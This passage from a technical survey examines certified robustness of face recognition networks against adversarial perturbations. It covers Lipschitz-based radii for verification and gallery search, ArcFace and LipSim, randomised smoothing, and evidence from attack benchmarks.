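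Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and makes the wrong class win by as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, the detectors still rejected every attack, but the second detector's certified share at ε = 0.1 fell from 75.0% to 8.5%. Trying several attacks per image and keeping the largest L′ raised that share to 77.5%. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the basic detector, and at most 0.9% fooled both the classifier and the second detector. The experiment did not test an attacker who tries to make the detector's own search fail, for example by looking for images where the gradients are uninformative.

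How many clean images a detector rejects depends on how close they lie to the decision boundary. Adversarial training of the CIFAR-10 network reduced the second detector's false alarm rate at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught over 99% of attacks.

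## From class scores to face matching

A classifier can choose only among the classes in its training data, but a face recognition system usually has to handle people who were not in that data, such as a company's new employees or travellers at a border. When in use, its network therefore turns each photograph into a vector, called an embedding, instead of a set of class scores. The system compares two faces by the distance or angle between their embeddings. A local Lipschitz constant bounds how far a small change to a photograph can move its embedding, and therefore how much that change can affect the comparison.

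### Embeddings and thresholds

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) trace fifty years of face recognition, from hand-crafted geometric methods to deep networks trained on very large datasets. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained FaceNet, a well-known deep network, to describe each face by 128 numbers that form a vector of length 1. They used between 100 and 200 million images of about 8 million people, and one of their tests used a million images of people who were not in the training data.

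Such a network can be used for two tasks. In verification, the system decides that two photographs show the same person if their embeddings are no farther apart than a threshold t. In identification, it compares one photograph with a gallery of known faces and returns the nearest one, or "unknown" if even the nearest is beyond the threshold. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024) draws the same distinction for voices. Robustness researchers such as Brau and colleagues also use "verification" to mean checking whether a network's decision holds throughout a given region, but here it always means comparing two faces.

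An attacker may want the system to stop matching a person to their own stored photograph (evasion) or to match the attacker to someone else (impersonation).

### The guarantee for two faces

Let f(x) be the embedding of photograph x, and let d be its distance from the embedding of a second photograph y. Suppose that L is a local Lipschitz constant of f on the ball of radius R around x, with l2 distances for both images and embeddings. A perturbation δ inside the ball moves the first embedding by at most L‖δ‖, so by the triangle inequality

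d − L‖δ‖ ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(y)‖ ≤ d + L‖δ‖.

The new distance stays on the same side of the threshold if

‖δ‖ < min( R, |t − d| / L ).

This is the classifier result with the gap to the threshold in place of the score margin. If the system accepts a genuine pair, no perturbation smaller than the radius can cause evasion. If it rejects two different people, no such perturbation can cause impersonation. If its decision is wrong, the radius only guarantees that these perturbations won't correct it.

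The formula assumes that the attacker can change only one photograph, such as the one taken at a gate, and not the one on file. An attacker who can change both by up to ε can change the distance by up to 2Lε. The certified radius for each photograph is then |t − d|/(2L), if L holds around both.

Many systems compare embeddings by the cosine of the angle θ between them. For vectors of length 1,

d² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 2 − 2 cos θ.

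A cosine threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a distance of √1.4 ≈ 1.1832. A genuine pair with cosine 0.7 is √0.6 ≈ 0.7746 apart, which is 0.409 below the threshold. Some published thresholds are squared distances. For example, Schroff and colleagues illustrate FaceNet with a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, which corresponds to a distance of 1.05 and a cosine of 0.45.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 10 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The certified l2 radius is then 0.041. A typical face crop has 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the radius covers a change of 0.041/√37,632 ≈ 0.0002 per value, or about 0.05 grey levels in an 8-bit image. The same radius covers a change of ten grey levels in a single value.

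With L = 1, the radius is 0.409, or only about half a grey level per value. Even this much smoother network would not be provably safe if every value changed by one level.

### Distances, cosines and angles

The system makes the same decision whether it compares distances, cosines or angles, but the proofs give different certified radii. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) prove that if a network has Lipschitz constant 1 and its embeddings have length 1, the cosine changes by at most the size of the perturbation. For a Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most L times that size.

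The same limit applies to the angle, measured in radians. As the photograph changes along a straight line from x to x + δ, its embedding traces a curve of length at most L‖δ‖ on the unit sphere. The angle between two embeddings is the length of the shortest curve joining them on the sphere, so it cannot change by more than L‖δ‖.

The table gives the certified radius for two pairs of photographs at the same threshold of 0.3, ignoring the cap at R.

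| Quantity in the proof | Same person, cosine 0.7 | Two strangers, cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.409/L | 0.231/L |
| Cosine | 0.400/L | 0.300/L |
| Angle | 0.471/L | 0.305/L |

The angle always gives the largest of the three radii, because neither the distance nor the cosine can change faster than the angle does.

In this example, the strangers have less protection against impersonation than the genuine pair has against evasion. A stricter threshold would reverse this but would not increase the total protection. The genuine pair is 45.6° apart and the strangers are 90° apart, so the two radii add up to 0.775/L for any threshold between these angles.

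### Searching a gallery

For identification, let g₁ be the nearest gallery embedding, at distance d₁, and let d₂ be the distance to the nearest embedding of anyone else. A perturbation of size ε can raise d₁ by at most Lε and lower d₂ by at most Lε. A known person therefore keeps the correct match within

r = min( t − d₁, (d₂ − d₁)/2 ) / L.

If the system answers "unknown", it cannot change its answer within a radius of (d₁ − t)/L. Both radii are again capped at R. Adding people to the gallery can shrink these radii but never enlarge them, because a new person may lie closer than the previous nearest rival.

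The term (d₂ − d₁)/2 is often too cautious. It assumes that the embedding can move straight away from one gallery entry and straight towards another at the same time, which requires it to lie on the line between them. Ghazanfari and colleagues derive a better radius for a task with the same structure, which is to decide which of two images looks more like a third. When all embeddings have length 1, the difference between the two cosines is the inner product of f(x) with g₁ − gⱼ. It therefore changes by at most ‖g₁ − gⱼ‖ times the movement of the embedding, and person j cannot overtake the correct match within

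(cos θ₁ − cos θⱼ) / (L ‖g₁ − gⱼ‖).

Dividing the numerator by ‖g₁ − gⱼ‖ gives the embedding's distance from the plane halfway between the two gallery entries. One has to check every rival gallery entry, as with the pairwise constants of a classifier.

Suppose a photograph has cosine 0.7 with its own gallery entry and 0.1 with a single rival, and the two entries have cosine 0.1 with each other. The simple formula rules out the rival within a radius of 0.284/L, since (1.342 − 0.775)/2 ≈ 0.284. The better formula increases this radius to 0.447/L, since 0.6/1.342 ≈ 0.447. The distance to the threshold, 0.409, is smaller than 0.447, so the certified radius rises from 0.284/L to 0.409/L.

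### Short raw vectors

A face network usually computes a raw vector, then divides it by its length. This division can greatly increase the Lipschitz constant. For example, the raw vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but after scaling they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. If every input in the ball has a raw vector of length at least r, scaling to unit length multiplies the constant by at most 1/r. A network with a constant of 1 before scaling can therefore have a constant as high as 10 afterward if its raw vectors can be as short as 0.1.

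The raw length also enters the certified radius directly. A raw vector of length ρ that moves by a smaller distance s can turn by an angle of at most arcsin(s/ρ). Suppose that the raw network has constant K and that the pair's angle differs from the threshold angle by Δ, where Δ is less than 90°. The decision then cannot change within

ρ sin(Δ) / K,

again capped at R. The genuine pair in the example has Δ = 27°, whose sine is 0.454. With K = 1, its radius is 0.454 if the raw vector has length 1, but only 0.045 if the length is 0.1. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, also found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector.

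The network has to produce longer vectors without becoming steeper. Multiplying the last layer by ten doesn't achieve this, because K grows by the same factor as ρ. Common face recognition losses don't reward longer vectors, since they depend only on the vector after it is scaled to a fixed length. This may partly explain why Paik and colleagues got very small radii when they applied a training method to typical face recognition systems.

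The radius may also vary with image quality. Some losses use the raw length as an indicator of quality. If blurred faces get shorter vectors, they also get smaller radii for the same K.

### LipSim: projecting onto the unit ball

LipSim, the network of Ghazanfari and colleagues, avoids the division. It judges how similar two images look and was not built for faces, but it also compares embeddings by their cosine. It has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. After these layers come two further steps:

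- The network adds a fixed vector to every raw embedding to make it longer. This doesn't change the distance between any two embeddings.
- It then projects the result onto the unit ball. The projection shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones as they are.

The vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) therefore stay 0.14 apart. Projection onto a ball never increases a distance, so the whole network has Lipschitz constant 1. However, the cosine guarantee requires vectors of length 1, so LipSim returns no answer when the vector before projection is shorter than 1. This never happened on the test data.

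Both steps have drawbacks for face recognition. Adding a large fixed vector makes all embeddings point in similar directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but after adding (5, 5) to both they are only about 10° apart. The Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the angles between different people's embeddings shrink. Refusing to answer may be what an evader wants. A system that compares plain distances doesn't need to refuse, because the guarantee |t − d|/L holds for embeddings of any length.

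Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three vision transformers. They tested both on NIGHT, a dataset in which people judged which of two images looked more like a reference image. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the human judgments when an attacker changed the reference image.

| l2 size of the perturbation | DreamSim | LipSim |
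|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

LipSim lost about ten points of accuracy on unaltered images but was far harder to attack. Its certified results were much weaker than its results under attack. A version with the same accuracy on unaltered images had certified agreement of 62.9% at a radius of 0.14, 35.4% at 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Requiring a larger gap between the two similarities during training raised the figure at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 82.9%. The true robustness lies between the certified and attacked figures.

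A separate attack altered each image to move its embedding as far as possible. With perturbations of size 1, DreamSim's average 1 − cos θ was about 0.6, where θ is the angle between the embeddings of an image and its altered copy. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and embeddings of length 1, such a perturbation can move an embedding by at most 1, so 1 − cos θ can be at most 0.5. DreamSim's constant must therefore be larger than 1.

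### FaceNet's triplet loss

The training loss determines how far apart the embeddings of different people lie. FaceNet's loss uses three photographs at a time: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of someone else. Training aims for

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

with α = 0.2. The loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this target, or zero if it meets the target. For example, if the squared distances are 0.6 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative, the loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1.

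Most triplets soon have zero loss, so Schroff and colleagues look for difficult ones within each batch of about 1,800 images. They found that always choosing the nearest negative can make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding. The formula suggests that this happens because collapsing lowers the loss of triplets whose negative is nearer than the positive. Their loss is above 0.2, and a collapse brings every triplet's loss to exactly 0.2. Schroff and colleagues therefore choose negatives that are farther away than the positive, but by less than the required margin. These triplets have losses below 0.2, which collapsing would raise.

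The target also implies a small certified radius, but only if L is bounded. If a triplet meets the target, the anchor's cosines with the positive and negative embeddings differ by more than 0.1. Those two embeddings are at most 2 apart, so by the gallery formula no perturbation of the anchor smaller than 0.05/L can bring it closer to the negative than to the positive. With L = 10, this radius is 0.005.

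### ArcFace's angular margin

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, train the network as a classifier of the people in the training data and discard the class layer afterwards. Each person j has a weight vector of length 1 in that layer, which serves as a centre for their faces. The score for person j is s cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the centre, and s = 64. For the correct person y, ArcFace replaces this score during training with

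s cos(θ_y + m).

The added angle m is the angular margin. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.5 radians, or 28.6°.

Suppose an embedding lies 40° from its own centre and 65° from another person's. Without the margin, the correct person scores 49.0 and the other person 27.0. The margin lowers the correct person's score to 23.3, which is below the other person's. For the correct score to be higher again, the embedding has to move within 36.4° of its own centre or farther from the other one.

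Deng and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the margin on half a million images of 10,000 people. On those training images, the margin reduced the average angle between an embedding and the centre of that person's embeddings from 50.5° to 38.5°. It increased the average angle between a person's centre and the nearest other centre from 59.2° to 65.8°. On the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, the angle to the person's own centre fell from 34.0° to 28.1°, but the angle between nearest centres rose only from 65.6° to 66.6°. For new people, the margin mainly pulled photographs of the same person together. The threshold in the earlier example, cosine 0.3 or 72.5°, would be too loose for a gallery of this size, because the nearest other person's centre is closer than that on average.

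Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose or age make the angles between photographs of the same person much larger. Pairs with these differences lie closer to the threshold, so for the same L they have smaller certified radii against evasion.

An angular margin measures distance between embeddings rather than between photographs. If a training image meets the full margin, its embedding must turn by at least m/2, or 0.25 radians, before another centre can be nearer. This gives a certified radius of 0.25/L in the image, which can be arbitrarily small if L is not controlled.

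The loss alone doesn't control L. Suppose an embedding takes a single number x as input, with person A's photograph at x = 0 and person B's at x = 1. One embedding turns steadily from 0° at A to 90° at B. Another stays at 0° up to x = 0.001, turns steadily to 90° by x = 0.002 and then stays there. Both place the two photographs 90° apart, so any loss computed from only those photographs is the same. But with a match threshold of 72.5°, an attacker who starts from A's photograph must change x by 0.81 to evade a match under the first embedding and by only 0.0018 under the second. The embeddings' Lipschitz constants, measured by the angle in radians, are 1.57 and 1,571.

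A wider angular margin can force L to grow, as a larger score margin does in a classifier. Increasing the angle between the embeddings of the same two photographs from 60° to 90° raises the smallest possible L by 50%.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) states the general rule as a theorem. If a decision stays the same when the embedding moves by less than ε, and the embedding network has local Lipschitz constant L, then the decision stays the same when the input moves by less than ε/L. The paper applies this theorem to classifiers that assign an input to the nearest of several stored examples, much as a face identification system matches a face to the nearest one in its gallery.

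To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise the network when an embedding moves too far. On MNIST, the resulting classifier kept about 53% accuracy under an attack of size 0.2, while networks without the penalty fell almost to zero. They call this robustness empirical rather than certified because they enforce the limit only at sampled points. Random noise seldom points in the steepest direction, so the true constant may be well above the limit they train for.

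### Jacobian bounds for 512 outputs

RecurJac can certify a classifier against one rival class by bounding only one row of derivatives, the gradient of the difference between two scores. ArcFace's embedding has 512 outputs, so bounding how far it can move in any direction requires all 512 rows. For a 112 × 112 colour image, that is about 19 million derivatives, each with a lower and an upper bound.

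RecurJac treats each output separately. Zhang and colleagues needed 10.5 seconds for the ten outputs of their CIFAR network. At that rate, 512 outputs would take about nine minutes, even on that fairly small network.

RecurJac's final step, taking the norm of the largest possible absolute values, also loses more accuracy with many outputs. With a single row and l2 distances, this step loses nothing if the derivatives are known exactly, because the signs of a vector's entries don't affect its length. With several rows, the signs can affect the matrix's norm because they determine how terms cancel. For example, some 512 × 512 orthogonal matrices have only 1/√512 and −1/√512 as entries. Such a matrix has norm 1, but taking the absolute values of its entries raises the norm to √512 ≈ 22.6. The certified radius would then be about 22.6 times too small, even before accounting for uncertainty about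 the neurons.

Dividing by length is a further obstacle because it makes each output depend on all 512 raw values, while the activation functions that RecurJac can handle act on each value separately. One can instead bound the local Lipschitz constant of the raw network and multiply that bound by 1/r, where r is a proven lower limit on the raw length.

Identification without a threshold avoids these problems. A raw vector v makes a smaller angle with g₁ than with gⱼ exactly when v · (g₁ − gⱼ) is positive, and dividing v by its length does not change that sign. This inner product is a single output, like a difference between two class scores, so Fast-Lip and RecurJac can bound its gradient directly. Verification still has these problems, because a pair passes a cosine threshold c if v · g − c‖v‖ is at least zero, and the length ‖v‖ again involves all 512 outputs.

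Depth is an even greater difficulty. The bounds of Shi and colleagues were already too large to be useful on typical images for networks with six layers, and Deng and colleagues used networks with 50 and 100. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, describe formal analysis of these systems, such as measuring their Lipschitz constants, as extremely time-consuming.

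## What has been measured and certified on face recognition networks

No published study appears to have run RecurJac or Fast-Lip on a face embedding network. The existing certificates come either from networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant or from averaging over random noise. Most of what researchers know about the robustness of ordinary face networks comes from attacking them.

### Why the Jacobian methods stop at small networks

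The obstacles to running these methods on a face network are width, depth and cost.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) ran RecurJac only on fully connected networks with at most 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. A matrix between two layers of that size has about 4 million entries. Using their program on a face network would require writing out each convolution as one large matrix. A typical ArcFace network first applies 64 filters to a 112 × 112 photograph at full resolution, which gives 802,816 neurons. A matrix between two layers of that size has about 640 billion entries and takes up 2.6 terabytes.

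Almost all of those entries are zero, and software that handles convolutions directly, as Shi and colleagues' does, doesn't need to store them. But the bounds grow quickly with depth. Between the four-layer and six-layer TinyImageNet networks, the average bound that Shi and colleagues proved rose by a factor of about 2.3 per layer. At that rate, a 50-layer network would have a bound of about 10²⁰. This extrapolation is crude, because the two networks differ in more than depth and face networks have shortcut connections between layers, but even a bound many orders of magnitude smaller would be useless.

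Bounding only the last few layers is much easier, but the resulting constant only limits how much the embedding can change when an inner layer changes. It doesn't limit the effect of an attacker's changes to the photograph, because the earlier layers may amplify them by an unknown amount.

One can also bound the distance between the embeddings of an image and its altered copy directly, without a Lipschitz constant, much as Fast-Lin bounds the lead of one class over another. Such methods exist for image retrieval, where a system finds the stored images most similar to a query. They avoid the looseness that comes from using a single slope for the whole ball, but their bounds still loosen with depth when they pass through many uncertain neurons.

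### A proof for 1-Lipschitz face networks

Paik and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant in advance. Their 2024 paper concerns open-set recognition, the usual case, in which the people to be recognised were not in the training data. Most earlier certification methods analyse class scores, which an open-set system doesn't have.

Paik and colleagues' main theorem is that a face recognition system is certifiably robust if its network is 1-Lipschitz in l2. Tsuzuku and colleagues had used the same kind of condition for classifiers, but face recognition systems compare angles, so Paik and colleagues needed a different proof.

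If the stored photograph stays fixed, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is the ρ sin Δ derived earlier. Here ρ is the length of the new photograph's raw vector, and Δ (below 90°) is the gap between the pair's angle and the threshold angle. The raw vectors the system accepts form a cone around the stored embedding, and ρ sin Δ is the distance from the new vector to the cone's surface.

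This radius is exact for the raw vector because some vector at that distance lies on the surface of the cone. It is only a lower bound for the photograph, since there may be no nearby photograph that produces that vector.

As with classifiers, the Lipschitz constant of 1 is only a matter of scale, because dividing the raw vectors by L does not change any decision. The theorem therefore guarantees a positive radius for any pair not exactly at the threshold, but the radius may be tiny.

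Common face recognition losses do not depend on the length of the raw vector, so they do not prevent the very small radii that Paik and colleagues found on typical systems. But when a classifier is trained on raw scores, smaller scores mean smaller score margins and usually a higher loss, so training discourages small scores.

Paik and colleagues therefore propose another training method, which they report gives large radii. They describe their implementation as a proof of concept, so it is evidence that the approach can work, but not that it is as accurate as the best ordinary systems.

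### How large the certified radius could be

Paik and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the radius that a 1-Lipschitz face network can achieve. A simple limit of this kind follows from the distance between two photographs.

Suppose photographs of two strangers are an l2 distance D apart, and the network maps them to raw vectors of equal length ρ at right angles. These vectors are √2 ρ apart. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot increase distances, so ρ is at most D/√2. With a cosine threshold of 0.3, sin Δ for this pair is also 0.3, so the certified radius against impersonation is at most 0.3D/√2 ≈ 0.21D.

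Suppose the two photographs are 112 × 112 colour crops that typically differ by 0.2 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. Then D is about 38.8 and the radius could be as large as 8.2, which is equivalent to changing every value by almost 11 grey levels. A network with constant 1 and embeddings of length 1 could certify only about half a grey level per value for the earlier pair with cosine 0.7.

The 1-Lipschitz condition therefore doesn't force the radii to be small. The hard part is training a network that comes close to this limit while still giving different photographs of one person similar directions. Network size may not be the main obstacle either. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports 1-Lipschitz ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters, although those networks sort images into a fixed set of classes.

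### Certified accuracy for pairs of faces

Researchers usually compare certified systems by their certified robust accuracy at a fixed radius ε. Brau and colleagues define this as the fraction of test samples that the model classifies correctly and certifies as robust at ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the fraction of samples that are correctly classified and actually robust at ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

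In face verification, each sample is a pair of photographs. If embeddings have length 1 and the angle between two of them changes by at most Lε, one can compute certified accuracy without running an attack. A genuine pair counts toward it only if its angle is below the threshold by more than Lε, and a pair of strangers only if its angle is above the threshold by more than Lε.

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious loss of security. Suppose the angles are normally distributed, with mean 45° and standard deviation 10° for genuine pairs, and mean 90° and standard deviation 4° for pairs of strangers. The threshold is 70°, and Lε is 0.1 radians, or 5.7°.

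| | No attack | Not certified at ε |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs rejected | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Strangers accepted | 3 in 10 million | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each | 99.7% | 98.6% |

In the last row, ordinary and certified accuracy differ by only about one percentage point, but the guaranteed limit on how many strangers could pass as someone else is about 600 times the ordinary error rate. This limit matters more than average accuracy at a border or a locked door, so a useful report would give separate certified error rates for genuine pairs and strangers.

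### Majority votes over noisy photographs

Randomised smoothing provides certificates without any access to the network's weights. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes a majority vote of the decisions. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. No l2 perturbation smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

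can change the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, and for p = 0.5 it is 0.

This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the photograph, however steep the original network is. The vote can flip only when Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, so dividing its current value by 1/σ gives the radius.

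When a network verifies a face against a fixed stored photograph, each noisy copy either matches or does not, so the vote works for people who were not in the training data. Certification methods that need predetermined class scores are unavailable for face recognition, but a vote needs only the decision. The claim in Paik and colleagues' slides that certification methods for classifiers are unavailable for face recognition is therefore too broad.

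The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies match, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With σ = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, the radius is 0.62. Spread evenly over a 112 × 112 crop, that is a change of about 0.8 grey levels in each value. Stronger noise would allow a larger radius, but only if the network could still recognise the face in most copies.

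A system can also average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Suppose every embedding f has length 1, and let z be standard Gaussian noise. For a direction u in the image and a direction e in embedding space, both of length 1, the slope of the averaged embedding is the mean of

(e · f(x + σz)) (u · z) / σ.

The first factor is between −1 and 1, and the average absolute value of u · z is √(2/π). The averaged embedding therefore has a global Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

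With σ = 0.25, this constant is 3.2. If the averaged embeddings of a genuine pair are 0.409 closer than the threshold distance, the certified radius is 0.128, about a fifth of the 0.62 from the vote. The bound on the constant must hold for even the steepest possible network, while the radius from the vote also depends on how consistently this network responded. A practical advantage of averaging is that the system can compute the average once and compare it with every photograph in a gallery. However, averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so the system needs a new threshold.

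Both certificates have a small chance of being wrong because they rely on a finite sample. They also apply only to the smoothed system, which has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for each photograph, and not to a single run of the original network.

### Changes to the face itself

When a person turns their head or puts on glasses, thousands of pixels in their image change, often by far more than any of these radii. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Perez and colleagues (2023) study such changes, which should leave the person's identity intact.

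Perez and colleagues use StyleGAN, a network that turns a vector called a latent code into a realistic picture of a face. InterFaceGAN finds directions in the space of latent codes that correspond to attributes such as age or pose. They limit how far a code may move along these directions and search within that limit for a variant of the face that the recognition network no longer matches to the same person. They also combine the approach with a certification technique, which gives guarantees for movements of the latent code.

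If G is the generator and f the face network, the local Lipschitz constant of f(G(w)) around a latent code w limits how far the embedding can move when the attributes change. This constant can be small even if f is very sensitive to pixel changes, because the generator cannot produce most pixel patterns that an attacker might use. A certificate for latent codes therefore complements a pixel certificate but can't replace it.

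The guarantee also depends on every allowed movement preserving identity. If the limit on movement is too loose, some variants will look like different people, and the network should not match them. If it is too strict, the certificate will leave out ordinary changes in appearance. The generator may also only approximate a real photograph, in which case the guarantee starts from a slightly different image.

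### Estimating ArcFace's constant from noise

In *Envisage*, Agarwal and Bhrany (2026) write that ArcFace's local Lipschitz constant under changes to the nose region of a face photograph is "bounded by" 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, based on 255 samples. Their system shows how a patient's face might look after nose surgery. It edits the nose region and copies all other pixels from the original photograph. They give the figure when discussing how well the edited picture preserves identity.

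If this number were a true Lipschitz constant for the cosine, it would give a remarkably strong guarantee. A genuine pair with cosine 0.7 and a threshold of 0.3 has a gap of 0.4, which would give a certified radius of about 33,000. Agarwal and Bhrany use 512 × 512 images and say the edits cover about 5% of the pixels, which is about 39,000 colour values. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an attacker would have to change each of those values by about 168 grey levels to reach the radius. If they run from 0 to 1, no possible change to the region would be large enough.

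Tests with random noise cannot provide such a guarantee. Suppose the cosine with a stored photograph depends linearly on n pixel values and has a gradient of length s. As in the earlier comparison of noise and attacks, the slope in a random direction is typically about s/√n. With n = 39,000, √n is about 198, so even the 95th percentile of the sampled slopes is 1.96s/198, about a hundredth of the slope an attacker could use. Taking more samples would not help, because the chance that a random direction reaches even half of the steepest slope is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

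For the whole embedding, a typical noise sample underestimates the steepest slope at that photograph by a factor of about 9 to 198, depending on how many directions in the image strongly affect the embedding. The factor is again about 198 if only one direction does, and falls to √(39,000/512) ≈ 9 if all 512 outputs respond equally strongly to separate directions. The network may be even steeper elsewhere in the ball.

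The symbol for the estimate has the subscript "n95", which suggests a 95th percentile. If so, about 13 of the 255 noise samples used to compute the stated bound exceeded it.

Using cosine can make the number smaller still. The cosine between the embeddings of a photograph and its noisy copy falls below 1 by about θ²/2 when the angle θ between them is small, so the fall is not proportional to how far the embedding moves. Suppose the embedding turns by 0.01 radians for each unit of noise. Noise of size 1 lowers the cosine by 0.00005, a ratio of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Noise of size 0.1 gives a ratio of 5 × 10⁻⁶, although the embedding is just as sensitive. For any smooth network, weak enough noise makes the ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

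The figure may still fairly describe how little ArcFace reacts to random noise in the nose region. It is a poor guide to deliberate changes, and it may be too low even for surgical edits, since these alter the shape of the nose in a coordinated way. A gradient-based search would give a much better estimate of the constant, though still a lower bound.

### Evidence from attacks

*FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition systems, found open-set systems more vulnerable than closed-set ones under different types of attack. One possible reason is that a closed-set network trains on the people it will later recognise, which can widen the gaps between their embeddings. An open-set system relies on embeddings of people it has never seen, and some of these may lie close to the decision threshold. The comparison doesn't show whether smaller gaps or larger Lipschitz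 constants cause the difference.

In the same tests, attacks using adversarial face masks were usually more potent than others, even against networks with adversarial training. These attacks make large changes to a limited region of the face. An l2 certificate covers such an attack only if the total change, measured in the l2 norm, is smaller than the certified radius, which is unlikely for a physical object. For example, changing a single colour value by half of its range already exceeds a radius of 0.41.

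*FACESEC* also found that the ArcFace architecture tended to be more robust than the others it tested. This advantage may come from the network rather than the angular margin, which fits the earlier argument that the margin alone doesn't limit L. Architectures are often paired with a particular training loss, but in wider comparisons of face networks, the architecture affected robustness more than the loss did, and larger networks were usually harder to attack.

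An attacker doesn't need the target network's weights, because adversarial photographs made with one face network often fool another, especially one with a similar architecture. *FACESEC* found that, in attacks without direct access to the target network, accurate knowledge of the architecture mattered significantly more than knowledge of the training data. Keeping the training photographs secret therefore offers little protection if the network follows a well-known public design.

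In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) set up a competition with ten attack methods. One track was for detecting attacked photographs and another for recognising faces correctly despite the attack. Defences are easy to compare when they are tested against the same attacks. But a defence that handles all ten may still fail against a new attack, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation within its radius.

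### A test suite in place of a Lipschitz constant

Zhang and Sun argue that neither of the usual ways to evaluate robustness is suited to checking a face recognition system bought from another company. Running strong attacks takes considerable effort and expertise. Computing a Lipschitz constant is extremely slow and needs access to the network's weights (white-box access), which a supplier may not provide.

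Zhang and Sun's alternative is RobFace, a fixed set of adversarial face images chosen because they tend to fool many networks. A user runs the system on these images and counts the errors. Zhang and Sun report a speed-up of about 200 times and describe the results as consistent with those from formal analysis and from attacks tailored to each system.

Agreement with a Lipschitz constant would be a weak test of such a suite. When Yang and colleagues compared robust CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated constant was almost no help in ranking them by accuracy under attack. Agreement with the results of strong attacks on the same systems is better evidence, because these attacks directly measure changes in the decision.

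If a system recognises a photograph correctly but makes an error on an altered copy, the size of the alteration is an upper bound on the original's input margin, as with any successful attack. A correct answer on the altered copy is much weaker evidence about the margin, because an attack designed for that system could still succeed with a smaller change.

How systems rank can also depend on which networks the suite's designers used to make the images. Attacks transfer best between similar architectures, so a system similar to those networks may make more errors than an equally robust system with an unusual design. A supplier could also train on a published suite, which would reduce errors on the suite's images without necessarily increasing the input margins of other photographs.
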